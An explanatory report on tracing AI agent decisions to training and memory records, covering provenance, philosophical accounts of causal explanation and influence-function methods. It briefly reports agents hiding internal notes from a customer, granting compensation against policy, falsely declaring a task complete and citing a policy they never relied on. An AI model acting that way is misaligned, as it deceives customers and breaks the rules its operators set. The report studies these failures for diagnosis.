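# Tracing AI decisions to training and memory records: when does the trace explain the behaviour?

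## What is being traced when an AI decision is traced to source records?

Tracing an AI decision to source records means identifying the stored items that may have contributed to it and working out what each contributed. These systems run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers set the model's internal numbers using a huge body of example text, and each example is a training record. While the system is running, other software may fetch notes, documents or past conversations and add them to the text the model receives, and each of these items is a memory record.

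Developers trace decisions mostly to repair faults. Auditors and courts want to know who is responsible for an outcome, and people affected by a decision usually want to know why it was made. One trace may not satisfy all of them.

### A refused refund

An online shop might handle refund requests with an AI agent, a language model running in a loop that reads messages, calls tools such as an order database, and acts on the results. The shop's policy lets customers return any product within thirty days, opened or not. A customer asks for a refund on headphones that she bought twelve days ago and has opened. The agent searches its memory, retrieves a note from an earlier case ("Opened headphones are not refundable"), and refuses.

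The note is false. In the earlier case, another customer tried to return opened headphones after forty-five days, and the agent correctly refused because the thirty-day limit had passed. A model then condensed that conversation into a lesson for future use and identified the wrong feature of the case as the reason for the refusal.

The shop is invented, but published tests include similar cases. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent finds internal notes raising concerns about a customer's past refunds and cites them as one reason for refusing a new one. Its written reasoning also includes the instruction to keep those notes from the customer. *MemComposer* (2026) has lessons like the shop's note. In one conversation about a cancelled flight, an agent offers a $100 travel certificate to someone who has only changed plans. A self-review attached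 to that turn records the policy violation and what the agent should have done instead.

Someone investigating the headphones refusal could point to any of these:

- the note, which was in the model's input at the moment of refusal;
- the earlier case, whose transcript is the raw material of the note;
- the policy document, which would have settled the matter and which the agent may never have opened;
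- the training examples from which the model acquired its habit of following notes that appear in its input.

The investigator can open and read the note, the transcript and the policy. The training examples are harder to examine because of how training works.

### What training does to an example

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. The training software takes an example and computes how much probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. From this it derives a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave the right tokens little probability. Then it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the step is

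$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(z, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $z$ for the example (in practice a batch of them), $\eta$ for a small step size and $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeats this an enormous number of times.

Each step can alter a large share of the weights, so the effects of millions of examples overlap in the same weights. Each step also depends on $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and so on every earlier step, which means the same example would have changed the weights differently had it come earlier or later. The finished model contains only the final weights. It may still reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, but without any pointer to the file it came from. The model also answers without looking up its training records. To learn for certain what one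 record contributed, a developer would have to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do record by record for a large model. Training data attribution methods exist for this reason, and they score training records by their estimated influence.

Single records may also be the wrong thing to look for. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEBUGLM* that complex behaviour typically comes from the overall character of one or more datasets, and that developers who train in several stages lack a principled way to find which data produced a given behaviour. The shop agent's habit of following notes, for instance, probably comes from a great many training examples in which the right answer agreed with a supplied passage, none of which need mention headphones.

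Mo and colleagues trained models to append a tag naming the source dataset whenever a special marker precedes the prompt. With five datasets, the tag was right for about 96% of held-out test items on average. A small separate classifier, trained only to sort responses by dataset, scored about 98% without access to the tagging model's weights. A high score is therefore good evidence that a response belongs with a certain dataset, but much weaker evidence that the dataset produced it.

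### How a memory record reaches the model

The weights of the shop's model stay the same from one customer to the next, and only the input changes. In retrieval, software compares the current request with a store of documents, selects the closest matches and adds their text to the model's input. Agent memory applies the same idea to records of the agent's own past.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design. The agent's memory holds pairs $(q_1, e_1), \ldots, (q_N, e_N)$, each containing a past request and what the agent did in response. When a new request $q$ arrives, the software turns it and the stored requests into lists of numbers, measures how closely each stored list matches the direction of the new one (cosine similarity), and puts the $K$ pairs with the closest matches into the input as examples to follow. In the paper's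 experiments, $K$ was four for an agent that answers questions about medical records and one for a driving agent. After the run, the software decides whether to store the new pair.

Designers of memory systems differ about what to keep. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) compares full transcripts, retrieved excerpts, a rolling summary and a store of extracted facts. For tracing, the most important distinction is between records of what happened and rules inferred from those records, which Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) draw in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The shop's transcript is an accurate record of what happened, but the note is a false rule inferred from it.

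Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software that writes such lessons often has only a record of whether a run succeeded or failed, which doesn't show which of the agent's many actions mattered. The agent then usually receives the lesson without the run it came from, so it cannot check the lesson. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests that includes customer service, builds a related error into its test memories, in which a past success is stored without the circumstances that made it right and becomes a default.

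Still, a memory record is readable. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) prints the prompt of a customer-service agent with its memory included as ordinary text. The memory lists "refund" as an action with a 99.5% success rate, and in one logged case a customer asks about the return policy and gets a refund. A reader can see without special tools that this memory might lead the agent to give refunds to customers who only asked a question. An investigator can also test a note's effect by deleting the shop's note, holding everything else fixed and running the request again. This requires a log, the stored record of one run with its inputs, retrieved items and outputs, because software may have rewritten or removed the note since that run.

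Wang, Panaganti and Zhou observe that deleting a false rule from an agent's memory does not delete the transcripts the agent produced while following it. A later round of summarising can produce the same rule from those transcripts again.

### Provenance

Provenance is the documented record of where an item came from, what was derived from it, and by which step. *PROV-DM* (2013), a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides the standard vocabulary, which has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. "Agent" is therefore a broader term here than in "AI agent", and covers both a shop and the software that acts on its behalf.

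Activities use entities and generate new ones. In a simplified version of the W3C notation, the refund case looks like this:

```
used(summarising, earlier-transcript)
wasGeneratedBy(note, summarising)
wasDerivedFrom(note, earlier-transcript)
used(handling-request, note)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, handling-request)
```

The five lines above do not justify adding a sixth, `wasDerivedFrom(refusal, note)`. The shop's log would contain the same last two lines if the model had received the note and ignored it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and the standard leaves open how to establish the rest.

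In the W3C provenance vocabulary, anything an activity uses counts as an influence on it, even if it made no difference to the result. From here on, this report uses "influence" more strictly, to mean the change a record causes in a model's behaviour compared with what would have happened without that record.

### Support and influence

A record supports a statement when its content gives evidence for that statement, whether or not the system used the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace AI agents, distinguishes support from causal dependence because the two require different tests. A reader can judge support by comparing the record with the statement. Testing for dependence requires comparing runs, for instance by replaying the request with the record removed, and a log generally doesn't show it.

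A record can also support a decision that it did not influence. Suppose a second customer asks for a refund on opened headphones on day forty. The agent retrieves the same false note and refuses, without ever opening the policy. The refusal is right and the policy supports it, but the policy had no influence on it. If the customer asks for a justification, the agent may well find the policy and cite it. The citation would pass any check of its content but would misreport what the agent had relied on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may cite a passage it did not use. An auditor who tests only whether decisions agree with the policy will find nothing wrong until the agent handles a case where the note and the policy disagree, such as that of the customer with the twelve-day-old headphones.

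In the opposite case, a record causes an action while supporting nothing. This happened when Lee and colleagues tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent types commands. One task was to look at a vase under a desk lamp, which in this simulation requires holding the vase. The agent's memory contained a rule, inferred from earlier successful runs, that such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is beside it or in hand. One of those runs contradicts the rule, because the lamp was lit with a pencil next to it for several turns and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. With the rule in its input, the agent switched on the lamp beside the vase, declared the task done and failed, although it solved the same task without memory.

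Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures across five memory designs, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. They traced 52% to a memory item that the agent had followed, and in 70 cases the item itself was wrong. These figures call for some caution because a language model assigned the causes by reading the agents' written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the labels reflect what that reasoning states and may miss what produced the outcome. Some failures also occur by chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it normally solved. A wrong decision that follows a false note in the input therefore suggests that the note had an influence, but showing this requires repeated runs with and without the note.

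Controlled comparisons show that the content of memory changes behaviour. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou gave one model thirty tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and varied only the written skills in its input. It succeeded on 23% of tasks with no skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones. The gap between 23% and 20% is about one task, so the harm from incorrect skills is unproven there. The gap between correct and incorrect skills is about six tasks, which is harder to dismiss. Xiong and colleagues found a larger effect over a long run. Their medical-records agent reached 39% accuracy when its memory stored only runs that matched the known answer, and 13% when it stored every run. Such results establish that memory influences behaviour on average, but they don't identify which record changed which answer, as the customer with the headphones would want to know.

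Suppose an investigator correctly traces every link from the record to the decision in the customer's case. The log shows that the agent retrieved the note, the transcript shows where the note came from, and reruns without the note end in a refund nearly every time. The customer now knows where the refusal came from, but she may still wonder why one line of text outweighed the date on her order, or why a late return turned into a rule about opened boxes. Philosophers disagree about how much of this an explanation must cover.

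## When does a causal history explain a decision?

The philosopher David Lewis gives the most permissive answer in *Causal Explanation* (1986). In his view, to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause a crash. Each of these has its own causes, so the history also includes the driver's upbringing and his grandmother's birth, and nobody could recount all of it. When people argue over whether the tyre or the drinking was *the* cause, Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of the history matters for their purposes.

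An explanation can therefore be small. It may name one cause, follow a chain of them, or mention only that the history includes an event of a certain kind. It may even state that something is absent from the history. If a CIA man is present when a head of state drops dead, someone who explains this as "just coincidence" tells the listener that the recent history includes no plot. Lewis also counts lasting conditions, such as "the retention of a trace", as events, so a note kept in a memory store for two months can be part of the history of a refusal.

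By this standard, the shop has explained the refusal to the customer with the opened headphones when it tells her that a stored note caused the refusal. Telling her about the late return behind the note would explain it further. Lewis lists faults that could still leave her dissatisfied. The information might be false, thin, unfounded, already known to her, badly organised, or about a part of the history that doesn't interest her. A bad guide to Melbourne's trams could have the same faults, he notes, so he sees no need for special rules about explanation.

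### What would have been different

Something can be part of the physical process that leads to an outcome and still have nothing to do with why the outcome occurred. Wesley Salmon held that explaining an event means tracing the continuous physical processes that lead to it. In *Explanation*, James Woodward recounts an objection from Christopher Hitchcock. A billiard cue strikes the cue ball and leaves blue chalk on it. The cue ball hits the eight ball, and some of the chalk rubs off. Chalk and momentum travel along the same path, but only the momentum explains why the eight ball rolls away. Another example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills dissolve and enter his blood, but he would not have become pregnant without them either.

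Lewis mostly avoids this objection because he defines causal histories in terms of dependence. An event belongs to the history if, without it, the outcome or some later link leading to it would not have happened or would have been much less probable. The ball would have rolled without the chalk, so the chalk is not part of the history. A log, however, also lists items that the model received but that had no effect on its decision.

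Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation must show how the outcome depends on the things it cites (a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises the main claims). On this account, X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention on X, meaning a change to X that leaves the other relevant factors alone. A good explanation therefore answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The intervention doesn't have to be practical, so a claim that a certain training record influenced a refusal has a definite meaning even when no developer can afford to retrain the model without it.

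The reviewer objects that "intervention" is a causal notion, so a theory that uses it to explain what "cause" means is circular. Woodward replies that describing an intervention on X takes some causal knowledge, but not knowledge of whether X causes Y. The reviewer thinks this reply works only for a theory of how to test causal claims. The objection matters little here, because an investigator who wants to know whether a note led to a refusal needs a test rather than a definition.

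Woodward also considers a gas that expands into a larger container. Following every molecule would show how the gas reached its final pressure, but not that nearly any other set of paths would have led to the same pressure. A complete record of every weight update in a model's training would likewise not show which changes to the training data would have left the refusal in place.

### Why this rather than that

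Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows an example about a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why there was one in India rather than elsewhere. Lipton uses the term "foil" for the alternative that did not happen.

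Lewis also had an account of such questions. His example was why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford. The answer is that Monash University invited him, because the invitation is part of the history of his trip and would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains would not answer the question, because it would have been part of both histories.

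Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton instead requires an explanation to cite a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not, Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones never had syphilis. Lipton admits that he has no general rule for what counts as a counterpart, or for cases that differ in several ways at once.

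He also says that the ideal experiment would compare Smith with a version of himself who stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that version, so Jones stands in for him. Rerunning the shop's agent with and without the note comes much closer to the ideal, because it doesn't require a second customer. Many reruns are needed, though, because language models usually generate tokens partly at random.

### Two documents that state the same fact

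Comparing runs with and without a record can still mislead. Imagine that a customer asks the shop's agent how long the warranty on a kettle lasts. The agent's input contains the product page and a warranty leaflet, and both give the term as two years. An investigator runs the request 100 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Documents in the input | Runs in which the agent answers "two years" |
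|---|---|
| Product page and leaflet | 98 |
| Leaflet only | 97 |
| Product page only | 97 |
| Neither | 4 |

Removing either document alone changes one answer in a hundred, a leave-one-out effect that could easily be chance. Together, the two documents account for 94 answers. Someone who deleted records one at a time and added up the effects would explain only 2 of those 94 and might conclude that the agent ignores its documents.

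Philosophers call this overdetermination. On Lewis's preferred analysis of causation, neither document is a cause, because the answer does not depend on either one alone. But he adds that his account of explanation does not rest on that analysis, and it allows the vaguer but true statement that at least one document in the input gave the term as two years. For Woodward, who wants an explanation to show the pattern of dependence, the best explanation is probably the whole table, since a single row would mislead.

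Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition for such cases. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Let $P$ be 1 if the product page is in the input and 0 if it is not, let $L$ do the same for the leaflet, and let $T$ be 1 if the agent answers "two years". Rounding off the table gives

$$T = \max(P, L)$$

Halpern and Pearl's definition allows us to test a possible cause after changing something else, provided that the other change does not alter the outcome while the possible cause stays the same. Removing the leaflet meets that condition, since the agent still answers "two years" from the page. With the leaflet gone, the answer depends on the page, so the page is a cause. By the same argument, so is the leaflet. Halpern and Pearl likewise count two arsonists as causes of a fire when both drop matches in a dry forest and either match would have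 burned it down.

In a later and stricter version, Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows the investigator to hold other factors at their actual values but not to change them. An event $X = x$ causes an outcome $\varphi$ if both occurred, if $X$ includes nothing superfluous, and if for some other value $x'$ and some set of factors $W$ with actual values $w$

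$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\; \neg\varphi$$

This means that in model $M$ and circumstances $u$, setting $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents $\varphi$. The leaflet was in the input, so the investigator may not remove it to test the page. Only removing both documents changes the answer, so the pair is the cause and each document is part of a cause. This distinguishes the kettle case from one in which the agent needs both documents, for example because one gives the model number and the other gives the term for that model. In that case, each document would be a cause by itself.

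Holding things at their actual values also helps when one record produces a decision before another can. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock was right behind. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so the cause is her throw rather than his.

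The shop's agent might likewise open the product page, find the term and stop, though it would have opened the leaflet next if the page had been missing. A deletion experiment would give much the same results as in the table. Only the log shows that the agent never opened the leaflet and that the page alone was the cause.

These verdicts also vary with the choice of variables. Halpern shows that if the model of an overdetermined forest fire includes variables for how the fire came about (lightning only, match only, or both), the lightning and the match are each causes again. His definition also allows $X$ to be changed to any alternative value. Suppose the agent follows the product page whenever the two documents conflict. An investigator who counts "the page gives three years" among the possible states of the page will find that the page is a cause on its own, while one who considers only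 its presence or absence will not. An investigator who suspects redundancy should therefore edit records as well as delete them. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a merit, because it shifts the argument to which model best represents the case. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that such judgments are therefore partly subjective, but denies that this makes causation itself completely subjective.

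A contrastive question does not show which of the two documents explains the answer either. Suppose someone asks why the agent answered "two years" for this kettle but "I don't know" for another whose documents omit the term. Both the page and the leaflet differ between the two cases, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when more than one thing differs.

### Triggering and structuring causes

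Nothing so far explains why the agent is ready to answer from its documents. The distinction between triggering and structuring causes in Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) can help explain this. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is what somebody did when installing the thermostat, which explains why it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

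In the refund case, the customer's request triggers the refusal. The retrieved note is part of the trigger because it also arrives in the input for this run. The training records are structuring causes because they set the weights, which make the model treat a retrieved line as a rule to follow rather than, for example, as text to translate.

The boundary between structuring and triggering causes depends on what counts as the system. Ludwig notes that a structuring cause is itself the triggering cause of the wiring. If the system includes the memory store as well as the model, storing the note changed the system's wiring, which explains why requests about opened headphones have ended in refusals ever since. If the system is the model alone, the note is only input.

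Dretske used this distinction to try to show how a person's beliefs and desires can explain behaviour even though nerve signals move the body. He proposed that learning gives an internal state control over some movement because of what that state indicates about the world. Ludwig thinks this fails. If a person had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what he did by his reasons, although he had no history of learning. One belief can also lead to very different acts. Someone who believes you have insulted him may do nothing, hit you or plot your downfall, depending on his other beliefs and desires, so the learning that first tied the belief to one kind of behaviour cannot explain the rest.

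Neither objection undermines the distinction between the two kinds of cause, but they suggest that a model's training history is a poor substitute for its current input. The same habit of following notes would have led to a refund if the note had read "Opened headphones are refundable within thirty days".

### Remembering and having a reason

A decision can match a stored record exactly without being caused by it. In *Remembering* (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher ask what separates remembering an event from merely describing it correctly. In their example, a man called Kent is in a car accident and later loses all memory of it through a blow to the head. A stage hypnotist who knows nothing about Kent then persuades a group of people, including Kent, that they have been in an accident, and the details happen to match Kent's. Kent now has correct beliefs about his accident, but he does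 not remember it.

A causal connection to an event is not always enough to make a later account of it a memory. In another version, Kent tells his friend Gray about the accident before losing his memory, and Gray later tells him the details again. The accident is then a cause of what Kent believes, but he remembers only what Gray told him, not the accident itself. Martin and Deutscher conclude that for someone to remember an experience, it must leave a trace in them that preserves its structure, and that trace must produce the later account.

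The agent's note is more like Gray's story than a memory of Kent's own. A model wrote it from a transcript, and the agent that reads it has no other connection to the late return. How the note got into the memory store also matters in practice. If the shop's owner had typed the same sentence in by hand, the agent would have refused in the same way, but repairing the summarising software would not have fixed the cause.

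Philosophers have had a similar dispute about reasons. Giving a reason for an action shows what counted in favour of it. Some philosophers held that this is all a reason does, and that it is a mistake to look for a cause behind it. *Functional Explanations* (2014) calls this position the Anti-Causal Thesis. One argument for it is that causes must be separate from their effects, while a reason is connected by meaning to the action it justifies.

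Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a good reason for an action, perform it, and still not have done it for that reason. He thought that when we say someone acted because of a reason, we mean that the reason caused the action. He also held that causation relates events however we describe them, so one event can cause another even if their descriptions are connected in meaning.

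When the customer returned opened headphones on day forty, the thirty-day limit justified refusing him, but the agent refused because of the false note. If reasons need not be causes, the shop could fully explain the refusal by citing the limit. If Davidson is right, "we refused you because of the thirty-day limit" includes a false claim about what produced the refusal. An explanation is called faithful when it names what the system relied on. Whether or not language models have reasons in the sense that people do, Davidson's argument shows why a justification that fits a decision may not faithfully explain it.

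### Four tests for a source record

Taken together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about any source record:

- Could the record reach the decision? This is the access test, and it excludes coincidences like Kent's hypnotist.
- Would the decision have been different without the record? Woodward's account makes this dependence test central, and the kettle shows that it must cover groups of records as well as single ones.
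- Does the record explain why this happened rather than some stated alternative? This is the contrast test, after Lipton.
- Does the content of the record show why the decision came out as it did? This is the intelligibility test. It corresponds to the part of explaining by reasons that shows what there was to be said for an action.

The headphones note passes the access test because the log shows it was in the agent's input. The transcript of the late return reached the decision only through the note. The policy document fails if the agent never opened it, even if its wording fits the decision well. Every training record passes because each one changed the weights, so the test excludes almost none of them.

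Suppose the agent refuses in 47 of 50 runs with the note and in 2 of 50 without it. The note then passes the dependence test. For the transcript, the result depends on where the investigator intervenes. Deleting the transcript today changes nothing, because the note already exists, but if the summarising software had never received the transcript, the false note would not exist. The policy's text had no influence because the agent failed to open it, but the refusal may well depend on that failure.

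Which records explain a decision depends further on what the question compares it with. The customer might ask why the agent refused her when it had accepted the same request in January. If the note was not yet in the store in January, it explains the difference. She might ask instead why someone with an unopened pair got a refund this morning. If the same note was in the input both times, it can't explain the difference, and the answer has to mention her opened box. Or she might ask why the agent followed the note rather than checking the policy. The explanation then probably lies in the agent's training or instructions, and more detail about the note will not help her.

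Intelligibility depends partly on who is asking. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* defines an explanation as a fact that the person does not yet know for certain and that would be an actual cause if it were true. The customer already knows that she opened the box, so that fact alone will not explain much to her. The note will, because she can read it and see at once how it leads to a refusal. The transcript will help her less, because it records a correct decision about a different problem, and she would also need to be told how the summary went wrong. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that even interventionists, philosophers who share Woodward's approach, leave such practical factors out of their accounts, although they often defend those accounts by citing the usefulness of causal information.

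### Whether the chain is enough

Someone who thinks the causal chain is enough of an explanation can argue that the contrast and intelligibility tests only select from the causal history. A contrastive question asks for one part of it, and a request for something intelligible asks for a part that the listener can follow. Requiring intelligibility could also do harm, because a shop that had to give a sensible explanation for a senseless refusal would be tempted to invent one. Lewis compares such requirements to a rule that every good explanation of current events must reveal the sinister doings of the CIA. People should be told whether the agency was involved, whatever they hope to hear.

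Even a little causal information can also be useful. Lewis defends the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", since this at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give the patient a real sleeping drug. Similarly, "a stored note caused it" rules out the possibility that a member of staff looked at the customer's claim and rejected it.

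Conversely, a chain can be accurate and still consist of the wrong facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species accurately without explaining anything that interests biologists. A provenance record that lists a note's author, date and file size may be like that. Dretske, whom *It Is What You Think* quotes, worried that our beliefs' being beliefs might be as irrelevant to what we do as "the fact that a brick was made in Hoboken" is to why it broke a window. The same worry applies to provenance, because the model receives the note's text and nothing about the late return, so the same text from any other source would have had the same effect. The late return explains why the note existed, which a developer needs to know, but not why the note led to a refusal.

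Even a causal history that is correct at every step can mislead. Davidson later described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and belief would have justified letting go, and they did cause it, but he did not let go for that reason.

Software can fail in a similar way. Suppose that the agent's input has a fixed size, that a long version of the note pushes the policy out of it, and that the model refuses refunds whenever it has no policy to read. Deleting the note would bring the refund back. The note would pass the access, dependence and contrast tests, and its wording would look like a reason for the refusal. But a note of the same length about delivery times would have done the same. (With training records the problem can be starker, because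 a record's content may have no visible connection to the behaviour it affects.)

Lewis could reply that the crowding out is just more causal history, and that the shop told the customer too little of it. That is fair, but what the shop told her was true and still gave her the wrong idea of why she was refused. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to replace the note's words with others of the same total length and check whether she was still refused.

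## How are training records linked to a model's output?

The ideal test of a training record's influence is to train a second model without that record and give both models the customer's request. The difference between their responses is the record's leave-one-out effect. But training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and testing a thousand suspect records would require a thousand new models, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the effect without retraining.

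*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) first turns the output into a number, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a completion after a given prompt. In the refund case, the prompt would be the customer's message and everything else in the input, and the completion would be the text of the refusal. An influence of 1 means adding a copy of the record to the training data would raise this log-probability by 1, making the completion about 2.7 times as probable. Values above 0.1 were rare in the paper's results.

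### The influence function

Most of these estimates build on a formula from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They calculate how fast the model's weights would shift if a record's importance in training changed by a tiny amount, rather than removing the record outright.

The formula needs two quantities, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of the loss on a record is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss on that record rises as that weight increases. The Hessian is a square table with one row and one column per weight, giving how fast each number in the gradient changes as each weight moves. It therefore measures how sharply the loss curves. The flatter the average loss is, the further the weights can move before it rises much.

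The derivation has five steps:

1. Suppose that training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ records, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. The slope at the bottom of the valley is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.
2. Give one record $z$ a little extra importance $\epsilon$. The bottom of the valley moves to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the new slope is zero: $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
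3. For a small $\epsilon$ the weights move by only a small amount $\Delta$. The slope of $R$ at the new point is then roughly the Hessian $H$ times $\Delta$, which gives $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$.
4. Solve for the shift: $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
5. Each record has an importance of $1/n$ to begin with, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. To get from the weights to the output, multiply by the gradient of the chosen measurement $f$:

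$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

From right to left, the formula multiplies how strongly the record pushes on the weights, how easily the weights move given the other records, and how much that movement changes the output.

A model with a single weight shows how well this works. The model always predicts the same number $\theta$, its training records are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on a record $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 5$. The gradients $\theta - z$ at that point are 3, 1 and −4, which sum to zero, as they should at a minimum. The Hessian is 1. The formula gives a shift of $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-4) = -\frac{4}{3}$ for removing the 9, which would lower the prediction to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives a prediction of 3, so the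 true shift is −2.

The error comes from the Hessian, which measures curvature. The curvature falls from 1 to 2/3 as the 9 is gradually removed, but the formula uses 1 throughout. Dividing −4/3 by 2/3 gives the correct shift of −2. With $n$ records, the formula gives $(\hat\theta - z)/n$, while the true shift is $(\hat\theta - z)/(n-1)$. Each record contributes a smaller share of the curvature as $n$ grows, so the estimate is 67% of the true shift for three records, 99% for a hundred and 99.9999% for a million.

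More data does not make the formula's estimate more accurate if the investigator removes a fixed share of the records. Suppose there are a thousand copies each of 2, 4 and 9. Adding up the formula's estimates for all thousand 9s gives −4/3 again, and the true shift is still −2. This matters for habits that come from many records, probably including the habit of following retrieved notes.

Koh and Liang also apply the formula to edited records by adding the influence of the new version and subtracting that of the old. Changing the 9 to a 6 gives an estimated shift of −1, which is exact here because the edit doesn't change the curvature.

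The assumptions behind the derivation don't hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With these changes, the method estimates how the finished model would change if a developer adjusted it to fit one record better while penalising changes to its weights and its other predictions. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining from scratch.

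### Retraining on many subsets

Leave-one-out effects can miss redundant records even when retraining is feasible. In the kettle example, removing either document alone changed almost nothing. To build datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output. A regression then gives each record a score, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts the output of a model trained on it as closely as possible.

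Suppose the kettle's product page and leaflet were training records and each row of the table were a separate model. The four models would answer "two years" 98, 97, 97 and 4 times out of 100. A simple regression gives a baseline of 27 and a score of 47 for each document. Unlike the leave-one-out effects, these scores show that both documents matter. But adding both scores to the baseline predicts 121 correct answers out of 100 for the model trained on both documents, because a sum cannot represent that either document makes the other unnecessary.

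Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It credits each record with the average change it makes when added to the training data, taken over every order in which the records could be added. The page adds 93 answers if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its credit is 47, and so is the leaflet's. The two credits add up to the 94 answers that the documents account for together. However, two documents that each contributed 47 answers independently would receive the same credits, so an investigator could not tell from the scores alone whether removing one document would matter.

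Thirty records have more than a billion subsets, so researchers sample only some of them. Even so, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a datamodel may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. The paper treats datamodels as an "oracle", an accurate standard for judging methods that need less computation. Datamodels often need too much computation to be practical.

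### Approximating the curvature

The influence function needs only one trained model, but a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla f$ for each output in many small rounds, then comparing the result with the gradient of every training record. Grosse and colleagues point out that this can take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and that the work must be repeated for each new output.

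Their alternative uses K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Martens and Grosse designed in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the value at the weight's input multiplied by an error signal at its output. K-FAC also treats these two factors as independent, so it can replace the layer's part of the Hessian with two smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, that part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two K-FAC tables have a million each.

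The refined version, EK-FAC, keeps the main directions that these tables identify and remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. Grosse and colleagues fit it once per model and reuse it for every output. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) notes that earlier work on influence functions had only reached models with hundreds of millions of weights. EK-FAC extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

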